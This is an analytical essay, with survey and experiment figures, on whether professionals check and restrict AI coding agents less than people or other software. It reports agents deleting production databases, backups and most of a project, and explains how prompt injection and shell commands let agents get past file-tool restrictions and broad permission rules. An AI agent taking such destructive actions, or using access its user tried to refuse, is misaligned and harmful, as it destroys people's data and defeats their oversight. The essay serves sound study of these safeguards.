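# Whether and why experienced engineers and executives apply weaker safeguards to AI tools

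## What would count as a weaker standard for AI tools?

Suppose a software engineer writes a script that deletes old customer records. Before running it in production (the live system that customers use), the engineer tests it on a copy of the data, asks a colleague to read it, and gives it a login that can access only the tables it has to change. A week later, the same engineer asks an AI coding agent to tidy the same database and lets the agent use an administrator's login for production. Nobody has tested the agent's actions, because nobody knows in advance what they will be. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, lost a database while using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a new website.

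The engineer with the two database jobs applies a weaker standard to the AI tool. More generally, people apply a weaker standard to an AI tool when, with the same stakes, they ask for less evidence before accepting its work, or give it more access, than they would with a comparable person or program. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as comparable, which requires some understanding of what these tools do and what engineers ordinarily demand.

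### How coding agents differ from other software

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text or code in reply to instructions. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. The software running it picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and repeats. A coding agent is an LLM connected to tools. When the model's output contains a command, such as one to edit a file or run a test, the surrounding program executes it and adds the result to the text the model continues from. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another command. Many agents show a permission prompt, which asks for the user's approval before they act, and many also offer an auto-approve setting that skips it. Unless someone restricts it, an agent typically has the access of the account it runs under,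 so an engineer's agent can do roughly what the engineer could do at the keyboard.

An AI agent asked to make the same change twice may write two different programs. Much conventional software is more consistent. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that a tool with fixed versions, inputs and configuration gives repeatable output, but that repeatability is not validation. A tool can be wrong in the same way every time. In airborne software, tools go through a formal process called qualification, and the level required depends on how much the tool could affect the software and how critical that software is. Variation between runs also matters less for code than for actions. Once an agent has written a function, a team can read and test it like any other code before anyone relies on it. When an agent sends a command straight to a live database, the team has no chance to check it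 before it runs.

Conventional programs often fail with a crash or an error message, whereas an LLM's mistakes tend to look as tidy as its correct output. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on such mistakes, in which 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six small tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input, yet passed automated checks that participants had been warned covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is good evidence that such defects are easy to miss, but it doesn't show whether people apply a weaker standard to AI code, because people write plausible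 bugs too and the experiment included no human-written code for comparison.

An LLM also takes in its instructions and its working material as one stream of text. If an agent reads a web page, a bug report or a comment in a file that contains a command, the model may act on it even though the user never asked for it. Attackers exploit this, which security engineers call prompt injection. Conventional programs have a similar problem when badly handled user input runs as code, but programmers have well-tried ways to keep input and code apart, and nothing equally dependable exists inside an LLM. An engineer who gives an agent access therefore also gives some of that access to whoever wrote the text the agent will read.

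### The ordinary safeguards

A standard for AI tools counts as weaker if it falls below what software teams already expect of people and programs. *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), brings together many of those expectations.

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change before the team accepts it. In the draft's description, "a person looks directly at the code to find issues". The draft also advises developers to read their own code, but not as a replacement for review by other people or tools. An engineer who reads an agent's code before accepting it is doing something between self-review and review by someone else. The engineer did not write the code but did set the task, and will tend to share any misunderstanding in the request.

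Testing means running the software to see whether it behaves as intended. NIST asks producers to test every release thoroughly, in set-ups like their customers', and to roll out updates in stages. Tests are less useful when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests, since both may contain the same mistake.

Teams also use network barriers and access controls to separate development and test environments from production, so that an error in one stays there. Least privilege, the rule that a program or person gets only the access a task needs, further limits the possible damage. The draft applies this rule to stored code, which only authorised "personnel, tools, and services" should be able to reach. NIST's general catalogue of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), applies it to users "or processes acting on behalf of users", as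 reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. A coding agent is such a process, so giving it an administrator's login for a small job breaks an existing rule.

Backups, and ways to return a system to its last working state, limit the harm when everything else fails, but a backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot delete it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the code editor Cursor misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and deleted the company's production database and all its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours.

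Second-person approval means that no one can change important software alone. SLSA's *Source*, part of an industry framework for securing the software supply chain, requires this at its highest level. Two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch, a version of the code that the organisation has placed under special controls. *Source* defines a trusted person as a human, so if an engineer instructs an agent and then approves the result, only one trusted person has agreed to the change, however many agents took part.

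SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", meaning automation that it has authorised for explicitly defined contexts and whose identity and codebase no single person can influence. One of its examples is Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside libraries a project uses. A coding agent may meet the letter of this definition, since a user's instructions change neither its identity nor its codebase. But exempting it would go against the rule's purpose, which is to stop one person from altering the software unilaterally, because one person's instructions largely determine what a coding agent writes. Separation of duties rests on similar reasoning. STIG Viewer's text of the NIST catalogue recommends dividing functions among different people, which makes abuse harder without an accomplice.

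None of this requires a human to read every line. NIST calls its examples notional, tells organisations to weigh risk, cost and feasibility, and lets each one choose human review, automated analysis or both. But it expects them to record exceptions and the reasons for them, and to revisit them periodically. A team that waives review for an agent's spelling corrections and records the waiver has kept its standard, unless it would refuse the same waiver for a contractor's script of equal risk.

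### Weaker than what?

Arguments about leniency towards AI slide easily between three comparisons, and evidence for one often ends up supporting a claim about another.

One way to look for a weaker standard is to compare how reviewers treat AI-written and human-written pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase, submitted for others to examine) of similar size and risk in the same codebase. Raw averages can mislead, because teams may give agents the routine jobs, which deserve quick approval whoever does them, and because some AI-written code isn't labeled. The cleanest test would give reviewers identical code, labeled as AI-written for some and human-written for others. Researchers could measure reviewers' effort by the time they spend and the comments they leave, and its effectiveness by how many planted defects they catch or how many bugs surface later. A recorded approval is weaker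 evidence than any of these. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* notes that human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted work is correct.

To find out whether AI tools are held to a weaker standard than other software, one would list which logins an agent holds, which environments it can reach, what tests it had to pass and who signed it off, then compare these with the same details for, say, a deployment script in the same organisation. The result depends heavily on which software is chosen for comparison. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, is a weaker comparison than it may seem. Engineers seldom read a compiler's output, and one could defend light checking of AI output on that ground, but a compiler works from a language with precise rules and generations of users have exposed its faults. An agent works from a request in ordinary English,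 which may leave the crucial requirement unspecified. A new script from a stranger is perhaps a closer match, though that comparison ignores the agent's track record, if it has one.

If an engineer approved each command in January and auto-approves everything in June, their standard may have weakened, but the tool may also have improved or the work may have become less risky. Separating these explanations requires repeated observations of the same people, along with records of the tool's version and error rate. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) reviewed 39 peer-reviewed studies published up to December 2024 and found a lack of longitudinal and team-based evaluations, as well as contradictory results on whether the assistants improved or degraded code quality. Dissanayake and colleagues did observe people twice, and participants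 fixed the hidden defects in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. However, participants had seen their first results in between, and a laboratory session cannot show how people behave over months of daily use.

### Three kinds of experience

"Experienced" is just as ambiguous, because it can refer to domain expertise, tool experience or job seniority. Domain expertise is skill in the work itself, such as software engineering or medicine. Tool experience is the amount of practice someone has with a particular AI tool. Job seniority is the authority to set deadlines, waive a review or approve a tool for a whole company. An engineer with twenty years of domain expertise may have used a coding agent for only a week, while a recent graduate may have used one daily since the first year of university. An executive who last wrote code a decade ago may have full authority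 but little of the current skill needed to judge a pull request.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-rated beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable association with fixing them. Only six participants were beginners and seven advanced, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, and a study of 36 people could have missed a modest association with agent experience. The study also doesn't show whether seniority matters, since its participants were between 19 and 35 years old and it did not compare job levels. Still, a finding about "experienced users" of an AI tool need not apply to experienced engineers, and still less to executives.

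### Complacency, bias and calibrated trust

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it has usually worked. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* describes an example from before LLMs, in which the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency sets in when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

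Automation bias means following an automated system's advice over contrary evidence, or failing to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a reviewer might notice that a billing function ignores refunds but accept the change anyway because they read in the agent's summary that refunds work. Complacency and bias overlap, and in practice it is rarely possible to tell from a missed defect which of them caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

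Neither term implies that trusting a machine is a mistake. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task; overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Calibrated trust can leave a good deal of work unreviewed. An engineer might let an agent rename variables unattended, because it has done so correctly hundreds of times and automated checks would catch a slip, but read every line the same agent writes for the payment system, where it has made errors before.

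Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. An engineer with an hour left before a deadline may accept code without reading it while trusting it very little. Review records and permission logs record only reliance. To find out whether overtrust caused it, researchers have to ask people what they expected the tool to do and compare the answers with how well the tool performs.

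## Do professionals check AI-written code less than code written by people?

In October 2025 Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals around the world who write code or manage developers and had used AI at work in the past year. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) says that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's recorded history). The questions behind these figures support a milder conclusion than that developers distrust AI code and let it through anyway.

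### How developers check their own AI code

In Sonar's survey, only 4% of respondents completely agreed with the statement "I trust that AI code is functionally correct". The other 96% includes people who somewhat agreed. Few engineers would probably completely agree with the same statement about a colleague's code, or about their own.

Sonar asked developers whether they agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", and 48% completely agreed, 27% somewhat agreed, 11% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 14% disagreed. Developers who don't always check may still check most of their code. For example, someone who reads everything except one-line fixes could honestly have chosen "somewhat agree". ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* claimed in its headline that nearly half of developers "don't check AI-generated code", 38% of them because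 it takes longer. Sonar's 38% are the respondents who said that reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing code by human colleagues, while 27% said it takes less. Sonar does not report asking anyone why they skip a check.

Sonar also counted agreement differently for the two claims. For the claim that AI often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable", its figure of 61% combines people who somewhat agreed with those who completely agreed. For the claim about checking, it counted only those who completely agreed. Including those who somewhat agreed would have raised the headline figure from 48% to 75%. The report's last chapter promotes Sonar's product, SonarQube, as "the essential verification layer for AI code", so the company gains if readers believe that distrust is high and checking is low. The full range of answers is therefore worth reading before relying on the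 headline, though Sonar's interest is no reason to doubt the counts themselves.

The question is also about an early step, the commit. In many teams, automated tests and a colleague's review come later, and a developer who commits code without looking at it may be relying on them. Whether that is sensible depends on how good those later checks are, which the question doesn't cover.

The bigger gap is that Sonar did not ask how many developers always check the code they wrote by hand. Without that figure, its survey cannot show that developers apply a weaker standard to AI code. Other published surveys seem to lack the figure too. ITPro cites an earlier survey by the software company Cloudsmith, in which 67% of respondents said they actively review code before deployment, but there is no comparison figure for that survey either. Many developers probably don't always check their own code, whatever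 tool they use. Even equal rates of checking would not mean equal scrutiny, because someone who writes a function by hand has to think about each line while typing it, whereas nobody has examined an AI-written function that its user commits unread.

The closest Sonar's data comes to a direct comparison is on static analysis, in which a program scans code for known kinds of fault without running it. Of the 799 respondents to that question, 49% said their team scans both developer-written and AI-generated code, 13% said it scans only developer-written code and 7% said it scans only AI-generated code. In total, about 62% scan developer-written code and 57% scan AI-generated code. The difference suggests that teams check AI code less, but it is small, and some of the teams that scan only developer-written code may have little AI code to scan. Answers about changes in practice suggest the opposite.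 36% said AI had made their organisation more rigorous in reviewing code quality, and fewer than a fifth said it had made their organisation less rigorous.

In Sonar's survey, 66% of developers with ten years' experience or less agreed that AI code often looks correct but isn't reliable, against 48% of those with twenty years or more. The less experienced group was also more likely to say that AI code takes more effort to review than human code (40% against 29%). Developers between these two groups answered much like the less experienced, at 65% and 42%. Sonar describes the most senior developers as more sceptical of AI output, which doesn't fit well with these figures. It suggests that they may use the tools for more carefully chosen jobs, or may believe they can catch the errors. They may also check less carefully. We can't tell which from the survey, because the published breakdown omits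 the most relevant figure, how many developers at each experience level said they "always check" AI code.

### How reviewers treat other people's AI code

Many professionals seem to keep the rule that a human must review AI code, even while they rely on AI for much else. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries for *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*. Most said they would not be comfortable using LLM-generated code in production without human review. Yet about half said they often or very often turned to an LLM rather than documentation or discussion with peers, though senior respondents reported this preference noticeably less often than the rest. A clear majority also said they often ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted LLMs to complete their tasks.

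These two habits conflict. A developer who reads every line of AI code but asks the same AI whether a library behaves as the code assumes has no independent source to check against. The survey can't show how common this is, because the researchers designed it to explore the range of people's experiences, and they warn against treating its proportions as estimates for the profession. The question about coworkers also covers several behaviours, so a person who skips dull meetings might answer "often" without trusting an LLM much. And the researchers did not ask whether respondents would be comfortable putting a colleague's unreviewed code into production, which many would presumably also refuse to do.

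When asked about both kinds of code, professionals have reported being stricter with AI-written code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matched questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests produced largely by AI. 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI work. If doubt remained after a review, 19.4% would block a human's pull request and 43.9% would block an AI's. Respondents were also less likely to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI work and more likely to reason through the critical cases themselves (55.2%, against 28.5% for human work). This is reasonable if the agent that wrote the code also wrote its tests.

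In a companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked how willing people would be to accept eight types of change without further explanation once the automated tests had passed. The respondents were apparently the same 239 people, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmations. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

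| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvements | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several operations at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
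| Login and security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Respondents were less willing to approve a change with little review if AI wrote it, and this held for every type of change. The gap was widest for restructuring, where the author promises that nothing will change for the user and tests may not be able to confirm it. For security-sensitive code, 78.2% gave AI and human authors the same rating, mostly because few would approve such a change with little review, whoever wrote it. The researchers found no sign that the gap varied with years of code-review experience. Only 19.2% said they applied the same entry criteria to a pull request regardless of who wrote it.

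The true difference is probably smaller than the table shows. The question about AI always came after the question about people, and its wording put more emphasis on the need for a human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship. Conscientious reviewers would also like to say that they are strict. The researchers recruited many respondents through open-source projects, where a pull request may come from a stranger who has never run the code. In the same survey, 60.7% described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as at least a minor problem. Some of the reported strictness may therefore be a response to careless strangers rather than to AI.

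That could also explain why these surveys and Sonar's seem to disagree. Sonar asked about code that developers had requested from an AI themselves, whereas Rahman and colleagues asked about code that someone else had submitted. The same developer could demand proof from a stranger's agent and still only skim what their own agent writes.

Records of real reviews are hard to interpret. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. They also cite a finding by Duma and colleagues that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that when humans do get involved, they are often steering the agent rather than examining its code independently. The extra rounds might reflect closer scrutiny, or worse code that needed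 more correction. Some pull requests might go unreviewed because people are careless, but others because the author abandoned an experiment or the change was trivial. Researchers have to hold the code constant to tell these explanations apart.

### Experiments that change only the label

Several experiments have given reviewers identical code and varied what they were told about its origin. In one large experiment, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four short pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Each piece came with a message that described the code as written either with or without AI assistance. The researchers also varied the fictional author's job title between Level 1 Engineer, a junior grade, and Principal Engineer.

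The AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome, including ratings of the code's quality, readability and security, ratings of the author, and the number of comments reviewers left. For the author's competence, the estimated effect was −0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely the ratings spread), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to +0.061. The data are therefore compatible with a slight penalty for using AI, a very slight bonus, or no effect. Job title did affect the ratings, as reviewers rated authors 0.178 standard deviations more competent when the same code was attributed to a Principal Engineer.

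The effect of the job title shows that the ratings could register a bias, but the AI label was easier to miss. The title stood at the top of the screen beside the author's name and picture, whereas the AI disclosure was one sentence in the message. Butler and colleagues did not check whether each participant had noticed the disclosure. Some clearly had, since 28 of 238 written remarks on AI-labelled reviews mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the others. Anyone who missed it would have pulled the estimated effect of the AI label towards zero.

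A more serious limitation is that reviewers can rate code poorly and still miss every bug in it, so the ratings don't show how well they checked it. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, eight in total, but Butler and colleagues did not analyse how many each reviewer found. The number of comments is at best a rough guide to effort. Some participants initially left none, even on code with planted bugs, and the researchers then began requiring at least one. Reviewers could therefore have been equally lax under both labels.

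AI use may also no longer have stood out to Microsoft's engineers, since 97.8% of the participants generated code with AI themselves. An earlier experiment gives this idea some support. According to Butler and colleagues' summary, *Competence penalty is a barrier to the adoption of new technology* (Gai, Hou and Tu, 2025) found that code reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers 9% less competent when the engineers had used AI. Almost all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI, whose ratings fell by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 among adopters. Only 41% of the engineers were adopters.

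The comparison can't establish that using AI makes people less suspicious of it, because people chose for themselves whether to adopt it, and those who did may have been less suspicious from the start. Even if using AI does have this effect, it only removes a penalty. Adopters rated AI users about the same as everyone else, and there was no sign that they were more lenient. The experiment also measured how reviewers judged the author, and someone can think less of a colleague for using AI without reading the code any more closely.

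Suspicion of machine-written code predates LLMs. In *Biases and differences in code review using medical imaging and eye-tracking* (2020), Huang and colleagues tracked the eyes and brain activity of people reviewing pull requests labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. Rahman and colleagues report that the participants were 37 students and that they accepted machine-labelled pull requests less often, though the association was small. The machine was an automatic repair tool that worked without a human author. Reviewers today may think quite differently about an LLM, and about a colleague who used one, so the result may not apply to code written with LLMs.

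### Where reviewers look, and whether they catch errors

Eye-tracking measures checking more directly than ratings do. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years in the industry, to review four Python files. Humans had written all of the code before the release of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it.

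Participants' eyes rested longer on AI-labelled code. The label made no practical difference for very short passages, but it added about 5 seconds to the 15 that people spent on a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a 25-line passage. The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points, since short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label did not change the length of the jumps. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on AI-labelled code without reading it more thoroughly.

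That conclusion rests heavily on the length of eye jumps as a measure of thoroughness. Someone who spends an extra ten seconds on a difficult condition may be thinking about it carefully without moving their eyes any differently. Besides naming an author, the label highlighted the passage and displayed the instruction that had supposedly produced it, and 14 of the 32 participants used that instruction in their review. Some went back and forth between the instruction and the code to see whether they matched, so part of the extra time may come from this comparison rather than from wariness of AI. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether anyone found them.

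The interviews afterwards showed that people's accounts of their own checking can be a poor match for their behaviour. One software test manager trusted AI code more than human code and said he or she paid it little attention unless there was time to spare, yet the eye-tracker recorded more time on the passages labelled as AI-written. Participants who trusted AI generally expected few logic errors from it and looked for untidy style, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. So a label can change what reviewers look for without changing how long they look. A reviewer who wrongly expects sound logic could spend a long time on a passage and still miss a serious logic error.

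Only a few of these experiments measured how well reviewers did the job. *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 28 developers as they validated and repaired code generated by Copilot. The researchers told only half of them where the code came from. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, those who knew put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. If so, knowing that an AI had written the code helped people deal with its faults, which is the opposite of what the worry about leniency predicts. This evidence is tentative because each group had only about 14 people.

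The most direct test is *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), in which 385 developers were each asked to accept or reject a proposed code revision. The revision was either correct or wrong, was labelled as the work of a human or an AI, and was set in either simple or complex code. This design can detect the failure that matters most, accepting a wrong change. According to Rahman and colleagues, the label had no statistically supported effect, whereas greater complexity made developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions. The study can't rule out a small effect of the label, and each participant judged only one revision. But it is the best evidence available on whether professionals let errors through because an AI made them, and it doesn't support the idea that they do.

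### What a label leaves out

Little evidence therefore supports the claim that professionals check code less *because* an AI wrote it. In these experiments, labelling code as AI-made led reviewers to look at it for longer, judge it or its author more harshly, or behave much as they did without the label. Reviewers were not more lenient in any of the experiments. Where AI use is already routine, the extra suspicion seems to fade, but only to the point where reviewers treat AI-written and human-written code alike.

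AI code may still get less checking than human code for reasons other than its label. These experiments deliberately remove every other difference between the two. In practice, AI code may be longer or more complex, and developers say it can look cleaner than it is. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, it was complexity that led people to make mistakes. If agents tend to submit more complicated changes than people do, reviewers will miss more errors in agents' work even if they treat both the same way.

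Reviewers also have more code to check. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 77.8% of respondents said that the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the rise moderate or significant. If the number of pull requests doubles and the hours for reviewing them stay the same, each gets half the time on average. A reviewer could then truthfully report holding AI code to a higher standard than human code, even though the project's reviewers check less of the code that gets merged.

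A study participant who sees an AI label on two pieces of code in half an hour has no time to get used to it. At work, the same person may accept an agent's changes every day for months. In one set of GitHub records, approval of agents' code eventually overtook approval of human code. Participants also know that researchers are watching, have no release waiting on their decision, and will never have to maintain the code they approve.

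In most of these experiments, participants review a change that somebody else submitted. A developer using a coding agent has set the task, wants it finished, and may have watched the agent work for twenty minutes. That developer has more reason than an outside reviewer to accept the result, and perhaps a stronger feeling of knowing what is in it. To find out whether such developers check AI-written code less, researchers would need to record how the same developers inspect AI-written and hand-written changes of similar size and risk before committing them, and then count the faults the developers missed.

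## Do AI tools get more access than other software would?

Professionals seem to be less strict about what an agent can access than about reviewing its work, though much of this laxity is older than AI. For example, a developer who reads every line of an agent's code before merging it may still let the agent run commands unsupervised on a laptop that holds the company's passwords.

### How an agent gets its access

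A coding agent normally has the same access as its user, including to files and saved logins. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that run hundreds of file operations and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) on the user's machine with that access.

Conventional services usually get less access than AI tools. An administrator setting up a nightly backup normally creates an account that can only read certain folders and write to one place. In SC Media's *The real crisis*, Ev Kontsevoy, chief executive of the access-control company Teleport, calls such an account "boring by design", because it does one thing and everyone knows what that is. A short list of permissions is much harder to draw up for a coding agent, whose next task might be to fix a typo or move a database.

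An agent can also be fairly compared with a text editor or a compiler that the developer starts by hand, not just with a backup service. Those tools also run with the developer's full access, and few people would call that reckless. So on a laptop, an agent gets roughly the same access as other developer tools. But a text editor's makers decided what it does before they shipped it, whereas an agent works out its commands as it runs, partly from text that strangers may have written. Package installers, which fetch outside libraries and can run code that comes with them, fall somewhere in between.

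Companies give AI agents access in several ways. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. Asked what identity an agent typically uses when it acts, 52% of respondents said an application's identity, 43% a shared service account, 36% the agent's own identity and 31% a human user's. Many organisations used more than one. On a separate question, 52% said that agents at least sometimes inherit access intended for a person or another system. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

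### What developers let agents do without asking

Permission prompts can narrow this inherited access. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent in Claude Code's manual mode starts with read-only permission and asks before it edits files or runs most commands. The user can approve an action once or create an allow-rule, which lets later commands of the same form run without a prompt.

An allow-rule matches the wording of a command, which may reveal little about what the command does. Suppose a developer blocks `rm`, the standard command for deleting files, but allows any command that begins with `python` so that the agent can run the project's tests. Python is a full programming language, so this rule lets the agent do almost anything that the developer's own account can do. For example, the agent could run a one-line Python program that deletes a folder, or one that reads a file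 of passwords and uploads it.

Many users have rules like this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules like the Python one, which it calls "essentially equivalent in practice". It doesn't make clear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. The share of all active users with a rule broad enough to run arbitrary code is therefore either about 48%, which is nearly everyone who wrote a rule, or about 24%.

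Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks. This counts sessions rather than people, so frequent users have more influence on the figure, and some sessions may have run on disposable virtual machines with nothing valuable on them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines people who turned off every check with people who got tired of approving one harmless command.

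The company published these figures to argue for auto mode, in which a separate model checks the agent's actions instead of the user, so it had a reason to make manual approval look weak. In August it made auto mode the default for many subscribers, and very broad allow-rules don't apply in that mode. The June figures therefore reflect users' habits before that change.

Some outside evidence on the same habits comes from UpGuard (2026), a company that sells software for managing cyber risk. It collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public GitHub repositories. The table shows how many of these files let the agent use a given command without a permission prompt.

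| Command | Share of files | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | 29.0% | Search for files, and run other commands on them |
| `rm` | 22.2% | Delete files permanently |
| `curl` | 21.3% | Download from, or upload to, any web address |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Send changes to the developer's online repositories |
| `python` | 14.5% | Run any Python program |
| `node` | 14.4% | Run any JavaScript program |
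| `bash` | 2.6% | Run any shell command |

At most 31.5% of files allowed at least one of the last three. That fits the lower reading of Anthropic's figure better, although UpGuard counted files rather than users and did so at least five months earlier. Its sample may also be unusual, since developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories.

Some of these developers probably didn't realise how much they had allowed. UpGuard explains that when a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to add a rule, which has to be broad enough to cover the next variation. The search tool `find` looks harmless but has an option that runs any other command. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding anything.

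None of this shows that developers are laxer with AI than with other software, because they don't usually write permission rules for programs such as text editors. GitHub Actions is a closer comparison. It runs jobs automatically, such as testing a project whenever its code changes, and the workflow files that define these jobs can state what each job may access. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, searched 10,008 public repositories and found explicit permission limits in 33% of workflow files but in fewer than 1% of 6,145 agent configuration files.

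I would expect a fair comparison to give a much smaller gap.

Madatha calls the finding only indicative, because the search found just 31 genuine cases in agent files, so a few missed cases would change the result. Many agent files contain instructions in ordinary English, such as a project's coding conventions, and a developer would have little reason to declare permissions there. Two-thirds of the conventional workflows declared no limits either.

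### Access in reported cases of damage

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing harm. In the first two groups, 42% of reports involved damage outside the project the agent was working on, such as damage to system files, personal documents or stored passwords.

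Confining the agent to its project folder would prevent much of that damage but also interfere with legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes (restricted areas a program cannot leave) that stopped agents from running tests or building the project, which leads people to turn them off. One Cursor user disabled the editor's delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

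In 80 of the 290 reports (28%), the user had auto-approved the agent's actions. Judging whether this made damage more likely requires comparing that share with how common auto-approval is across all sessions. If a quarter of all sessions run without permission checks, as Anthropic's figure suggests for Claude Code, about a quarter of the reports would involve auto-approval even if it made no difference. The comparison is rough because the reports cover 13 different tools, and people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a session that went well.

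In 31 reports, some of which are also among the 80, prompts gave the user too little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which even a careful user can't judge without opening the file. Limits could also fail without the user's knowledge. In 77 reports, restrictions on the agent's built-in file tools did not cover shell commands, so the agent could use a shell command to open a file that those tools were blocked from opening. Some agents therefore had access that their users had tried to refuse.

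### Do agents get more access than people?

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) is the most direct survey on this question. In December 2025, a research firm working for Teleport telephoned 205 infrastructure security leaders at organisations with 500 or more employees. It asked how the access they grant AI systems compares with what a human would get for the same task. Of the respondents, 51% said the AI had slightly more access and 19% said significantly more.

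Teleport sells access controls for AI systems, and it defines AI broadly enough to include compliance automation and incident detection. A tool that watches every server for intruders may have good reason to read more than any single employee does. Answers of "slightly more" could reflect sensible decisions like this. The 19% who answered "significantly more" are harder to explain this way, but that group is about 39 people.

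Teleport also found AI-related incidents at 76% of organisations that gave AI more access than its tasks needed, compared with 17% of those that didn't. Both rates appear to include suspected incidents. Organisations that use AI more might both give it more access and have more incidents, so the comparison can't show how many incidents tighter access would prevent.

In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, although most of these only somewhat agreed. Baron gives no matching figure for employees or conventional programs. SailPoint's *The Rising Risk of AI Agents Expanding the Attack Surface* (2025), from another company that sells identity software, reports that agents often require broader privileges than traditional human and machine accounts. Their work may require this. But AIwire's account of the SailPoint survey (2025) says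 that people usually need a manager's approval to get access, while IT staff often give it to agents directly, faster and with fewer checks. This is a weaker standard for agents if the access is equally sensitive.

### Unapproved AI among executives and security leaders

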